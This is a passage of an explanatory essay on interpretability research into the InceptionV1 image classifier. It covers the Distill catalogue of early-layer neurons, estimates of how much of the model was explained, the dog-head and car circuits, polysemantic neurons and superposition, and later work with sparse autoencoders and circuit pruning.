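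For vision networks, the in-between case looks most likely. A researcher studying a new convolutional network can expect to find curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, and knows to look for the latter about 30% of the way through, so $c$ is small for these families. But these are only two families, both from early layers. Nobody has measured $r$ for a whole network, let alone for two networks as different as an image classifier and a language model.

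The tools for studying features may transfer to other networks less well than the features themselves. Zimmermann and colleagues' adapted method took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics processor to generate one batch of images for a neuron. The existing method produced no coherent images for vision transformers, and they left those networks out of that part of the experiment. Someone studying a new design may therefore have to rework the tools before checking whether it has the same features.

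## The catalogue of the first five layers, and how much of the model it covers

In April 2020, the Distill group published a catalogue of all 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b. It sorts them into families that seem to detect similar things, such as the ten curve detectors and the fifteen high-low frequency detectors. Most of the other 1,031 neurons have no article of their own, so the catalogue is the main record of what the group thought they did.

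The catalogue grew out of Olah's attempt to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the model. The group began with the early layers because they are the easiest to study. They contain relatively few neurons, and a researcher can trace any circuit back to the pixels in a few steps. The group compared the exercise to the story, which some historians doubt, that Dmitri Mendeleev discovered the periodic table by writing each element's properties on a card and rearranging the cards. Their point was that sorting things can be useful before anyone has a theory to justify the order.

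Hundreds of neuron numbers are hard to remember, so the catalogue shows each neuron as its feature visualisation. The group treats this picture like a variable name in a computer program, which is a label and not a full description. Clicking on a neuron shows its weights to the 50 most strongly connected neurons in the previous layer and the 50 most strongly connected in the next. A reader who suspects that the group chose only the tidy circuits can therefore look at others.

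### From edges to object boundaries

In conv2d0, 85% of the 64 neurons are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item about the catalogue. Gabor filters detect edges, and colour-contrast detectors respond to a change between two roughly complementary colours, such as blue and yellow. About ten neurons belong to neither family.

Both families are messier in InceptionV1 than in other vision models the group had examined. The group suspected that too little of the training signal reached the first layer, because the model predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train. Szegedy and colleagues had attached two extra classifiers during training to deal with this problem, so if the group is right, the classifiers only partly worked.

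The 64 neurons of conv2d1 include complex Gabors, which detect an edge whichever side is dark and tolerate small shifts in its position. They are named after the "complex cells" neuroscientists found in animals. Other neurons in the layer respond to coarse patterns, or to colour contrasts in a similarly flexible way.

Detectors for simple shapes start to appear in conv2d2, which has 192 neurons. The layer has line detectors, tiny curve detectors, corner detectors and a single detector of very small circles. These detectors are not very selective and fire moderately even when their shape is incomplete. The layer also has many texture detectors and colour centre-surround neurons, which respond to one colour in the middle of their window and a different one around it.

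The 256 neurons of mixed3a are much more varied. Some detect small circles or eyes, which the network builds from the early curves and the small-circle detector in conv2d2. Others detect triangles, which the network builds from lines. "Triangle detector" is a reasonable description of what excites these neurons, but it is misleading about their use, because later layers often seem to use them simply to find several edges at once, or combine them with many other neurons to find the outline of a convex object.

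Finally, mixed3b has 480 neurons and mixes simple features with fairly sophisticated ones. Its boundary detectors, which rely partly on the high-low frequency detectors, look like edge or curve detectors at first glance. Another family detects shapes made of curves, such as spirals and S-shapes. Oriented fur detectors respond to fur that parts, like the hair on a person's head. They combine simpler fur detectors from mixed3a, arranged so that their directions converge. The layer also has crude detectors for very small heads.

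### How the black-and-white detector works

One of the simplest circuits in the catalogue belongs to a neuron in mixed3a that detects the absence of colour. Almost all of its large weights are negative, and they come from neurons that detect colours. If $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are the activations of those colour neurons, $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the sizes of the negative weights and $b$ is the bias, a simplified version of the detector is

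$$
a=\max\Bigl(0,\;b-\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,c_i\Bigr),\qquad w_i>0.
$$

Something has to make the neuron fire when no colour is present, and negative weights can't do it. This simplified version uses a positive bias. With a bias of 6, three colour neurons and a weight of −2 from each, the results are:

| Picture | Activations of the colour neurons | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 |
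| Faint red tint | 1, 0, 0 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 |
| Strong red | 4, 0, 0 | 6 − 8 = −2 | 0 |
| Several strong colours | 4, 4, 4 | 6 − 24 = −18 | 0 |

Any one strong colour silences the neuron. The group summarises this as the logical expression NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …). The second row shows that this is only approximate, since a faint tint weakens the response without stopping it.

A detector like this may help the network because some ImageNet classes probably contain more black-and-white photographs than others. The group points to another neuron that responds to black-and-white portraits.

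This explanation is short and easy to check, but it depends entirely on the earlier neurons being labelled accurately. If some of the neurons labelled as colour detectors also responded to a certain texture, the same weights would make that texture suppress the black-and-white detector too.

### How much the family names are worth

The families are ad hoc collections that people defined, and the group warned readers not to take them too seriously. It suspected that some are "real", but described many others as categories of convenience or said it had low confidence in them. Their main purpose was to help researchers find their way around the model and split the work into smaller pieces.

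Researchers also studied some neurons far more closely than others. They spent months on the ten curve detectors but only a few minutes on many other neurons. A few neurons were about to have whole articles written about them.

Anyone can download the taxonomy as five JSON files, one per layer, and count the neurons outside the named families. Their share is only a rough guide to how much the researchers failed to understand. A neuron in a low-confidence family counts as sorted even if nobody could say exactly what it detects, and a neuron may be left out because it doesn't resemble any others, even if its function is clear.

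In mixed3b, the leftovers seem to reflect a real difficulty in describing the neurons. The group was frustrated that many of them no longer have a simple description in terms of edges and textures but are not yet specific to any object. For example, some seem partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. Mixed3b is the last layer in the catalogue, and the problem might have been worse in later layers.

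An automatic method would have avoided the group's personal judgement, but such methods can mislabel neurons. Net Dissect, an earlier method, labels each neuron with the concept on a fixed list that best matches its activity, so the label is wrong whenever the right description isn't on the list. In mixed3b, it labels many apparent curve and boundary detectors with objects that a layer so close to the input is unlikely to recognise. It matches neuron 372 with cats, while the group thought the neuron detected whiskers that point left.

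People who invent new descriptions may also see patterns that aren't there. The group asked whether its families reflect real clusters of features or a somewhat arbitrary taxonomy that is useful to people. The best evidence that at least some families are real is that they also appear in other networks, but the group had carefully compared only a few of them.

### Coverage by neurons, parameters and computation

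Coverage is the share of a model that researchers have explained:

$$
\text{coverage}_u=\frac{\text{units of kind }u\text{ in the explained part}}{\text{units of kind }u\text{ in the whole model}}.
$$

The unit $u$ can be a neuron, a parameter or a step of computation, and the answer depends heavily on which one we choose. Szegedy and colleagues list the number of outputs, parameters and multiply-adds for each stage of InceptionV1. A multiply-add multiplies a weight by an activation and adds the result to a running sum. We calculated the totals and percentages here from their figures, leaving out the two extra classifiers used in training.

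| Layers | Neurons | Parameters | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2,700 | 34 million |
| conv2d1 and conv2d2 | 256 | 112,000 | 360 million |
| mixed3a | 256 | 159,000 | 128 million |
| mixed3b | 480 | 380,000 | 304 million |
| First five layers | 1,056 | about 654,000 | 826 million |
| Whole model | 5,808 | about 6.8 million | about 1,500 million |
| Share in the first five layers | 18% | 10% | 55% |

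The share of computation is so much larger because convolution reuses its weights. The network applies every filter in mixed3b at 28 × 28 = 784 positions, but every filter in mixed5b at only 7 × 7 = 49. So mixed5b has more than three times as many parameters as mixed3b but does less than a quarter as many multiply-adds.

The shares of parameters and neurons are probably better guides to how much work remains than the share of computation, because a filter needs explaining only once, however often the network applies it. Judging by parameters or neurons, at least four fifths of the model appears to lie outside the catalogue.

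These percentages measure how much of the model is in the catalogued layers. The group did not claim to have explained everything in those layers, so the percentages are upper limits on the catalogue's coverage. The 10% figure for parameters is a very generous limit, because naming a neuron doesn't explain the hundreds or thousands of weights that lead into it.

The original paper's parameter count for conv2d0 also looks wrong. The paper lists 2,700 parameters, but a layer of 64 filters, each 7×7 with three input channels, should have 7 × 7 × 3 × 64 = 9,408 weights. Correcting this would change the first five layers' share of the model's parameters by only about 0.1 percentage points.

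### Why the neuron counts differ

With Distill's figure of around 10,000 neurons, the catalogue would cover about 11% of the model instead of 18%. The difference comes from what counts as a neuron.

The count of 5,808 includes only the outputs of the twelve named layers. Inside the nine Inception modules, the 1×1 convolutions that come before the larger filters have another 1,472 channels. Adding them gives 7,280, which fits the figure of roughly 7,000 that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used. The trained file's three softmax outputs add 1,000 class scores each, which makes

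$$
5{,}808+1{,}472+3{,}000=10{,}280.
$$

This is close to 10,000, although the group may have counted differently, and the extra classifiers could have neurons of their own.

The 11% therefore compares two different kinds of count, because the catalogue's 1,056 neurons don't include the 272 intermediate channels in the first five layers. Including intermediate channels on both sides gives 1,328 out of 7,280, which is again 18%. That seems the fairer figure, although the group did not catalogue the intermediate channels and usually multiplied them out of its weight diagrams.

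The trained network may differ slightly from the published design, but in the first five layers the design's total of 1,056 matches the catalogue's. Small differences in the later layers would hardly change the percentages.

### The part studied closely

The ten curve detectors are 2% of the neurons in mixed3b and 0.17% of those in the whole model. Adding the fifteen high-low frequency detectors brings the total to 25 neurons, or 0.43% of the model.

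Shah's estimate of around 50,000 parameters for the curve circuit would be 0.7% of the model's 6.8 million. But this comparison assumes that he counted parameters as they are stored in the network, and the group's method of multiplying weights together can produce a very different number. Consider only the last step of the circuit, from mixed3a to the ten curve detectors. The network stores it as a 1×1 convolution from 256 channels to 32, followed by ten 5×5 filters that read those 32 channels:

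$$
256\times 32+10\times 5\times 5\times 32=16{,}192.
$$

Multiplying the two sets of weights together gives each detector 6,400 weights, or 64,000 for all ten. That alone is more than Shah's estimate for the entire circuit, so he can't have counted every multiplied-out weight. He may have counted stored parameters, or only the multiplied-out weights between families that matter to the explanation. In the second case, the circuit's true share of the stored parameters could be well below 0.7%.

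The group's most thorough explanation therefore covers less than 1% of the model, whether measured by neurons or parameters, and the catalogue's brief descriptions cover at most 18% of the neurons. Either number could be a reasonable estimate of how much of InceptionV1 people understood by 2021, depending on how good an explanation has to be.

### Names, connections and working copies

It helps to separate three levels of explanation.

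A *named neuron* is one for which somebody has described what mainly excites it. "Black-and-white detector" is such a description.

An *explained connection* is a grid of weights whose signs and positions make sense given what the neurons at both ends detect. The negative weights from colour neurons to the black-and-white detector are an example.

A *reproduced function* is one that somebody has rebuilt from the explanation and compared with the original. This is the most demanding level.

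A picture comes before any of these. In 2017, the appendix to *Feature Visualization* showed generated images for every neuron from mixed3a to mixed5b, which by the paper's figures is 5,488 neurons, or 94% of the model. These images don't count as explanations, and the appendix adds only brief remarks about some of the layers, such as that the textures in mixed3b are more complex than those in mixed3a but still very local.

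| Work | Neurons | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix to *Feature Visualization* | 5,488 | Pictures, mostly without names |
| Early-vision catalogue | 1,056 | Named neurons, with explained connections in selected circuits |
| *Curve Detectors* | 10 | Named neurons, tested in detail |
| Equivariance article, main example | 8 | Explained connections |
| *High-Low Frequency Detectors* | 15 | Explained connections |
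| *Curve Circuits* | 10 | Reproduced function, for drawn curves |

The circuits for dog heads and cars in *Zoom In*, which are in later layers of the model, also reach the level of explained connections. The two articles on branches and weight banding don't fit on the scale, because they describe how neurons and weights are arranged in networks rather than explaining particular neurons.

Mixed3a and mixed3b alone form 256 × 480 = 122,880 pairs of neurons, each with its own weights. The catalogue shows the strongest 50 connections into each mixed3b neuron, about a fifth of the pairs, but its text discusses very few of them. The ten curve detectors account for 2,560 pairs, and the group did not explain all of those either.

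Counting pairs somewhat overstates the task, since one explanation can cover many pairs. Rotated copies are one example. The black-and-white detector is another, because one sentence explains almost all of its large weights. But someone has to check each family before relying on a shared explanation, and the group published such checks for very few.

Even a working copy can explain only part of the network's behaviour. The hand-set curve detectors, for example, leave out how the network handles colour and texture.

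### The share of accuracy explained

Measuring coverage by counting neurons or parameters treats them all as equally important, which they almost certainly aren't. Most people would want to know how much of InceptionV1's ability to classify photographs the explanations account for. Olah and colleagues accept that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a whole model's behaviour, but they hope that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about behaviour down into claims about circuits.

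For a part of the network that someone has rebuilt, it is possible to attach a number to this. Let $A_{\text{full}}$ be the accuracy of the original network, $A_{\text{removed}}$ its accuracy with the part disabled, and $A_{\text{copy}}$ its accuracy with the rebuilt part in place of the original. The share of that part's contribution that the explanation captures is then

$$
\frac{A_{\text{copy}}-A_{\text{removed}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{removed}}}.
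$$

As an invented example, suppose the network classifies 90% of photographs correctly, 88% without its ten curve detectors, and 89.5% with hand-set ones in their place. The explanation would then account for 1.5 of the 2 lost percentage points, or 75%. The Distill group does not seem to have published real numbers like these for any part of the model.

The result would need careful interpretation in any case, because the contributions of different parts don't add up to 100%. Disabling ten neurons may reduce accuracy only slightly if other neurons detect similar features, as the double curve detectors in the same layer do. Disabling all of mixed3b would reduce accuracy to chance, because everything the later layers receive passes through it. Nobody could therefore obtain the share for the whole model by measuring each circuit separately and summing the results.

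The catalogue can't be tested this way. To replace a neuron, a researcher has to know what number it should output for every photograph, and a family name such as "oriented fur detector" doesn't specify that.

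## Later layers: dog heads, cars and neurons with several meanings

The catalogue stops at mixed3b, where the Distill group already found some neurons hard to describe. *Zoom In* covers two more circuits from later layers, one for dog heads and one for cars. The group could read the dog-head circuit much as it had read the curve circuit. The car circuit exposed a problem that the Circuits thread never solved. Some neurons are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated things), and the weights between such neurons are very hard to interpret.

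### Dog heads facing left and right

A dog can face either way in a photograph, and the label should be the same. Olah and colleagues found that, over three layers, one set of neurons in the network detects left-facing dogs and a mirrored set detects right-facing ones. At each step the two sets inhibit each other. Neurons in a further layer then respond to dogs facing either way. The group calls this pattern "unioning over cases". It is more elaborate than responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snouts, which the network could have done instead.

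A simplified version with made-up numbers shows what the inhibition achieves. Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one position. Each pathway subtracts the other's evidence, and the final detector $D$ adds the two results:

$$
L=\max(0,\,l-r),\qquad R=\max(0,\,r-l),\qquad D=L+R=|l-r|.
$$

| Picture | $l$ | $r$ | $L$ | $R$ | $D$ | $l+r$, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
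| Head facing left | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Head facing right | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Jumble of dog parts | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A detector that only added the evidence would respond most strongly to the jumble, but inhibition prevents any response to it. This is why Olah and colleagues say the circuit behaves somewhat like XOR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The real circuit is less tidy, because parts of heads also influence the later detectors through more direct routes that bypass both pathways.

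The positions of the weights also fit this account. Some neurons in the pathways respond to a head attached to a neck, and their weights from head detectors are positive only on the side where the head should be. In the merging step, the area where a head excites the final detector extends from the centre in one direction for left-facing heads and in the other for right-facing heads. The snout can therefore be at the same point whichever way the head faces.

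### A car detector that the next layer breaks up

The car circuit starts with neuron 4c:447, the car detector mentioned earlier. It responds to car windows in the upper part of the image area it covers and wheels in the lower part. *Visualizing Weights* shows this arrangement in a single picture. For each position in the neuron's grid, the group generated an image from the combined weights of all the input neurons. The images broadly show car windows above wheels.

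Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, mixed4d, the network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that seem to be mainly for other things, especially detecting dogs. We might have expected mixed4d to have its own car detector that takes most of its input from 4c:447.

"Zoom In" calls this superposition and describes it as "in some sense, deliberate". The layer mixed4c already has a neuron for cars alone, and the network mixes cars with dogs only afterwards, so it isn't mixing them because it can't tell them apart. The paper's explanation is that sharing neurons frees others for more important tasks, and does little harm if cars and dogs rarely appear together.

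### Neurons with several meanings

The group's standard example of a polysemantic neuron is neuron 55 of mixed4e, or 4e:55. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* showed generated images of cats, foxes and cars for this neuron. *Zoom In* describes it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

The generated images contain distinct objects: the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues therefore reject the idea that these share some subtle property, such as a pair of round shiny things that could be eyes or headlights.

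The final dog-head detector also responds to two kinds of picture, but both show dog heads, so the group doesn't count it as polysemantic. That classification depends on a person's judgement of which things are related. It's easy to judge that cats and cars are unrelated, but many neurons that fall between these two cases are probably much harder to classify.

### Three features in two neurons

A layer can store more features than it has neurons if the features rarely occur together. Suppose two neurons, with activations $n_1$ and $n_2$, have to represent three features: floppy-eared dogs, pointy-eared dogs and cars. For simplicity, each feature is either present at full strength or absent. A floppy-eared dog adds 4 to the first neuron, a pointy-eared dog adds 4 to the second, and a car adds 4 to both. Three neurons in the next layer can then recover the features:

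$$
\text{floppy}=\max(0,\,n_1-n_2),\quad
\text{pointy}=\max(0,\,n_2-n_1),\quad
\text{car}=\max(0,\,n_1+n_2-4).
$$

| Picture | $n_1, n_2$ | Floppy | Pointy | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy-eared dog | 4, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointy-eared dog | 0, 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Car | 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Both dogs | 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Floppy-eared dog and car | 8, 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The next layer recovers the features perfectly in the first three rows, where only one is present. When both dogs are present, the two neurons have the same activations as for a car, so the next layer detects a car and no dogs. When a floppy-eared dog and a car are present, it detects both, but the car is twice as strong as it should be. These errors are called interference.

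The interference here is severe because two neurons leave little room for a third feature. In a layer with $n$ neurons, at most $n$ directions can all be at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. So a layer with several hundred neurons could hold many extra features with only slight overlap between any two.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. In one experiment, small networks had to compress 20 artificial features, some more important than others, into five numbers and then reconstruct them. If $x$ is the list of features, $W$ the weights and $b$ the biases, the reconstruction is

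$$
x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx+b).
$$

Without the ReLU, the network kept only the five most important features. With the ReLU, it did the same when all the features were always active. As features became active less often, it began to store extra ones, because they were rarely active together and the ReLU could remove small amounts of interference.

Elhage, Olah and their colleagues knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated superposition in a neural network, so even Olah evidently did not regard the car circuit as proof. They demonstrated it using artificial data, and thought it very unclear how far their results would apply to real networks.

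Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. Suppose there are only two features, a dog that adds 4 to both neurons and a car that adds 4 to the first. The first neuron is polysemantic, but $n_2$ gives the dog and $n_1-n_2$ gives the car, even when both are present. The features don't interfere, because there are no more features than neurons. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* is about this distinction. It matters because without superposition, a researcher only needs to find the right combinations of neurons, while with superposition there are also more features to find than neurons.

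### Why the weights stop making sense

In his 2020 slides, Olah described reverse engineering a network as two steps, neither of them easy. The first is to understand all the neurons correctly, and the second is to understand the weights that connect them. Polysemantic neurons make both steps harder.

If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, there are 25 possible connections between meanings. The network has one weight for all of them (or one grid of weights, if the convolution's filter is larger than 1 × 1). The weight might be positive because car fronts are evidence of trucks, because cat faces are evidence of kittens, or for several such reasons at once. Some of the 25 connections may be side effects that other weights cancel out. A path through three such neurons has 125 possible combinations of meanings.

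In the example with three features, the weight from the first neuron to the car detector is +1, but a floppy-eared dog on its own doesn't activate the car detector, because the bias of −4 cancels its contribution. A researcher who had named the first neuron "floppy-eared dog" from its most obvious pictures would wrongly conclude from the weight that floppy ears are evidence of a car. The weight makes sense only alongside the second neuron's weight and the bias. In a real layer, a researcher might have to consider hundreds of weights together to understand any one of them.

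Superposition could also hide features completely. Suppose a feature adds a little to the activation of each of 50 neurons, all of which respond much more strongly to something else. Neither the neurons' top photographs nor their generated images would show the feature. In the slides, Olah asked whether researchers never see some "hidden features" for this reason. *Visualizing Weights* suggests that, because some neurons are polysemantic, something important and subtle could also be hiding in the many small weights that the group had no time to examine.

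For some layers, the group had a way around the problem. The narrow 1×1 convolutions inside the Inception modules are often polysemantic, and the group skipped them by using the multiplied-out weights described earlier. But this is risky when a circuit depends on a ReLU. In the dog-head example, multiplying out the weights and ignoring the ReLUs gives

$$
(l-r)+(r-l)=0,
$$

so the final detector would appear to have no connection to either kind of evidence. *Visualizing Weights* reports the same cancellation in a real neuron, the boundary detector 3b:345. High-frequency detectors two layers back both excite and inhibit it, depending on the context, but the multiplied-out weights show almost no effect. Skipping over a whole layer of polysemantic neurons could therefore erase the computation that the researcher wanted to explain.

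### How well the group tested the two circuits

There is much less evidence for either circuit than for the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues listed seven arguments for the curve detectors, and later articles developed those arguments in detail. For the dog-head detector, Olah and colleagues relied mainly on generated images, photographs and the weights. They considered the generated images and photographs together quite strong evidence.

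In his slides, Olah uses photographs and a generated image together to interpret neuron 4b:409. The photographs that activate it show dog heads, but they would also fit a snout detector with a large window, or a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads. The generated image has a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as on a head, which makes "dog head" the more likely description. Later experiments on feature visualisation make this argument look weaker than it did in 2020.

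Controlled experiments are harder for dog heads than for curves, because a dog's head is too complex to draw from two numbers. The group suggested using a 3D model to produce heads at different angles, but acknowledged that some of its tests took a lot of effort for such abstract features. It expected arguments from the weights to remain easy to apply, but this is true only where the neurons at both ends of a connection have clear meanings, as they seem to in the dog-head pathways.

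Neither circuit has a published counterpart to the 800 hand-labelled patches or the hand-set network. In the car circuit, the weights show that the network spreads the car feature over dog neurons, but this is useful storage only if later layers can recover the feature. *Zoom In* reports no test of this. One could remove the weights from 4c:447 to the dog neurons and check whether the network gets worse at classifying cars.

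### The missing follow-up on dog heads

*Zoom In* promised an article on dog heads that would include a test that involved editing the weights. That article never appeared in the Circuits thread, and neither did one on cars or superposition, although Distill's index still has a notice that more articles are coming.

The circuit appeared again in December 2020, in the article on equivariance by Olah and colleagues. One figure shows the detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads merging into the final detector, with weights that are mirror images of each other. This supports the description of the circuit, but the evidence again comes from inspecting the weights, not from changing them to see what happens.

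The group seems to have run at least a simple version of the editing test. In a 2020 slide on editing circuits to change a model's behaviour, Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks causes the network to misclassify animals that face right. This is what the explanation predicts. In the simplified example, setting $R$ to zero leaves the response to left-facing heads at 4 and reduces the response to right-facing heads from 4 to 0.

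However, the slide gives no method or numbers, so we don't know how many photographs the group used, how often the network got them wrong, or whether it still classified left-facing animals as well as before. The last matters most, because removing a useful neuron could make the network worse at classifying all animals. The result is encouraging, but it can't replace the article the group had promised.

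### What the group said about the problem in 2020

Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda" and wrote that they had "only scratched the surface" of understanding one vision model. They did not say how many of InceptionV1's neurons are polysemantic. Olah's slides list this as an open question, along with why such neurons form and whether a researcher could detect them without inspecting each one.

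According to the slides, the group understood an estimated 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. If the early layers are the 1,056 neurons in the catalogue, the group understood about 2,150 of the remaining 8,900, or 24%. This figure is rough because it relies on one person's rounded estimates. Polysemantic neurons probably explain only part of the drop, because later layers also have more neurons and the group had spent less time on them.

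*Zoom In* proposes two remedies. The first is to "unfold" a network, replacing its polysemantic neurons with a larger number of pure features. In the example above, this would mean replacing the two neurons with three, one for each kind of dog and one for cars. The arithmetic is easy once we know which combinations of neurons to use, but finding those combinations was hard. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* said that its researchers had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". Existing research on separating mixed features was of limited help because it mostly concerned known features in models that generate data.

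Later researchers pursued versions of this idea. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) splits a polysemantic neuron into purer "virtual" neurons according to the circuits that feed it, for example separating a neuron's response to mazes from its response to hairy dogs. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* instead uses sparse autoencoders, which learn the combinations automatically.

The second remedy is to train networks that have no polysemantic neurons. If the group was right that superposition saves neurons, such a network would probably be larger or less accurate. It would also have different weights from InceptionV1, so even if this worked, InceptionV1's later layers would remain unexplained.

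## Work on InceptionV1 after 2021

The Circuits thread left two obstacles to explaining the rest of InceptionV1. Polysemantic neurons made many weights unreadable, and every detailed explanation took people a lot of time. After 2021, a few researchers, mostly alone or in small teams, worked on one problem or the other. They mainly used sparse autoencoders to deal with polysemantic neurons, and they wrote software that picks out circuits automatically to save labour.

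### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. If $x$ is the list of activations at one position in the image, then

$$
x\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+c_i).
$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $b$ is a constant bias. The number of features $m$ is usually several times the number of neurons. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features should be. It learns all the other quantities from the activations that many photographs produce, by minimising

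$$
\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x),
$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction on the right-hand side of the first formula. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Ideally the second term would count the active features, but a count changes in jumps, and training works by small adjustments. The usual substitute is the sum of the features' strengths, with every direction kept at length 1.

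Suppose one curve adds 4 to a first neuron and 2 to a second, while another curve adds 4 to the first neuron only. A researcher looking at the first neuron alone can't tell the curves apart. When the activations are (4, 2), the autoencoder could describe them with one feature per neuron, at strengths 4 and 2, for a total of 6. But if it has learned a feature that points along (4, 2), it needs only that feature, at strength $\sqrt{4^2+2^2}\approx 4.5$. The penalty favours the smaller total, so training tends to find the first curve's direction.

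The penalty also distorts the result. If a feature has true strength $s$ and doesn't overlap with any other, the strength $f$ that minimises $(s-f)^2+\lambda f$ is $s-\lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=2$, a feature of strength 10 is given a strength of 9, and one of strength 0.8 is given a strength of 0. An autoencoder may therefore be poorly suited to determining what a neuron's weakest firings mean.

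### The missing curve detectors

Liv Gorton applied this method to the model's first five layers in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, a June 2024 workshop paper. That was 9.7 years after Szegedy and colleagues described the network. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b leave two large gaps in the circle of orientations, and Gorton's autoencoders found curve features that fill gaps of this kind. No single neuron represents these features, so people who examined neurons one at a time had not seen them.

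Gorton also took apart one of the double curve detectors, the neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. The autoencoder split its activity into two curve features and a remainder, and the remainder shrank as Gorton raised the penalty. The two curve features are what we'd expect if the neuron does two separate jobs. The shrinking remainder is harder to interpret. It may have been noise, but a higher penalty also suppresses weak features that are real. (The paper numbers this neuron both 359 and 349, so anyone repeating the test should identify it by what it responds to.)

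The Distill group had studied this family more closely than any other, but its neuron-by-neuron approach still missed some members. The group knew there were gaps because a family of rotated copies should cover the whole circle. Most families have no such rule, so if a detector for one kind of dog's ear exists only as a combination of neurons, the other ear detectors would give researchers no reason to look for it. The catalogue of the early layers therefore probably omits features in other families too, and nobody knows how many.

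Gorton describes the work as a very early report, and argues from examples without counting how many of the autoencoders' features are interpretable. In mixed3a and mixed3b, the work covers only two branches, so it could miss features that the network spreads over several branches.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) tries to automatically find families of features that are rotated copies of each other. An ordinary autoencoder treats a curve and the same curve turned by 90 degrees as two unrelated features. A group crosscoder takes the activations for a photograph and reconstructs the activations for 32 versions of it, made up of the original and its rotated and mirrored copies. Each feature therefore has 32 directions, one per version. If two features are rotated copies, their directions should match once one feature's list is shifted, so a program can do some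 of the sorting that the Distill group did by eye. The study used mixed3b because earlier researchers had already described its families, which provides some check on the results.

### Why the copy has to be exact

Gorton mentions in a footnote that a port of InceptionV1, a copy converted for use with another software library, was faulty. The fault has large consequences for anyone who wants to build on the Distill articles.

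If a conversion slightly shifts the range of the pixel values or pads the edges of a layer differently, InceptionV1 may still label most photographs correctly, and its users may never notice. But somebody checking a claim about neuron 379 needs that neuron to receive the same inputs through the same weights as it did in 2020. Otherwise, if they can't confirm the claim, either the claim or the copy could be wrong.

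Ports of InceptionV1 became hard to avoid after 2021, because much of the field had moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch. For example, two of the studies below used Lucent, a PyTorch version of the Distill group's Lucid, to make their images. The safest precaution is to run the same photographs through the original file and the port and compare the activations layer by layer, because comparing only the two networks' accuracy isn't enough.

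### Removing connections to find a circuit

The diagrams in *Zoom In* show only a few connections. The car detector 4c:447, for example, appears with three inputs, for wheels, windows and car bodies. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez ask what justifies choosing these connections, and how much of the detector's activity would remain if the network contained only what the diagram shows.

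Their method answers the second question by deleting connections. The unit they delete is a kernel, the grid of weights from one channel to another. If $f$ is the activation they want to preserve and $a$ is the output of a kernel at one position, the kernel's score is the average over positions of

$$
\left|\,a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\right|.
$$

A kernel scores highly if it is active and a small change in its output would change $f$. The researchers add up each kernel's scores over many photographs, keep the kernels with the highest totals, and set the rest to zero without retraining.

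They tested this method and two similar ones on five networks, including InceptionV1. In each network, they chose 60 filters at random from the third convolutional layer onwards and ran 2,000 ImageNet photographs through it, two per class. They pruned at 13 levels, keeping from 99% down to 0.1% of the relevant kernels, and measured the correlation between each filter's activations before and after pruning. In all five networks, the methods that used gradients preserved the activations better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights. The Distill group usually chose connections by the size of their weights, so this suggests that its diagrams may not always show the connections that matter most.

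Some filters' circuits can shrink much further than others. The clearest success was in AlexNet, where Hamblin and colleagues reduced one filter's circuit from 12,864 kernels to 13, about 0.1%, while its activations stayed highly correlated with the originals. The small circuit mostly detects a magenta dot to the right of centre, although the filter's feature visualisation looks much more complicated. Correlation is a lenient test, though, because it doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations.

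They also used the method to study a polysemantic filter in AlexNet that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders. They found one subcircuit that kept the response to terriers and largely lost the response to cylinders, and another that did the opposite. The two shared most of their kernels in the first layer and diverged after that. If the filter were detecting some hidden property common to terriers and cylinders, the same kernels should have produced both responses. When the team divided the same pictures at random into two mixed groups, the resulting circuits were nearly identical. This supports the view that such neurons combine separate computations. Olah and colleagues had argued this for 4e:55 from its pictures alone, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on that neuron.

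### The car circuit, found by a program

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, started from pictures of a concept instead of a chosen neuron. For each pair of neurons $m$ and $n$ in neighbouring layers, their program computes

$$
s_{m,n}=|a_m|\;\frac{\partial \lVert a_n\rVert}{\partial a_m}
$$

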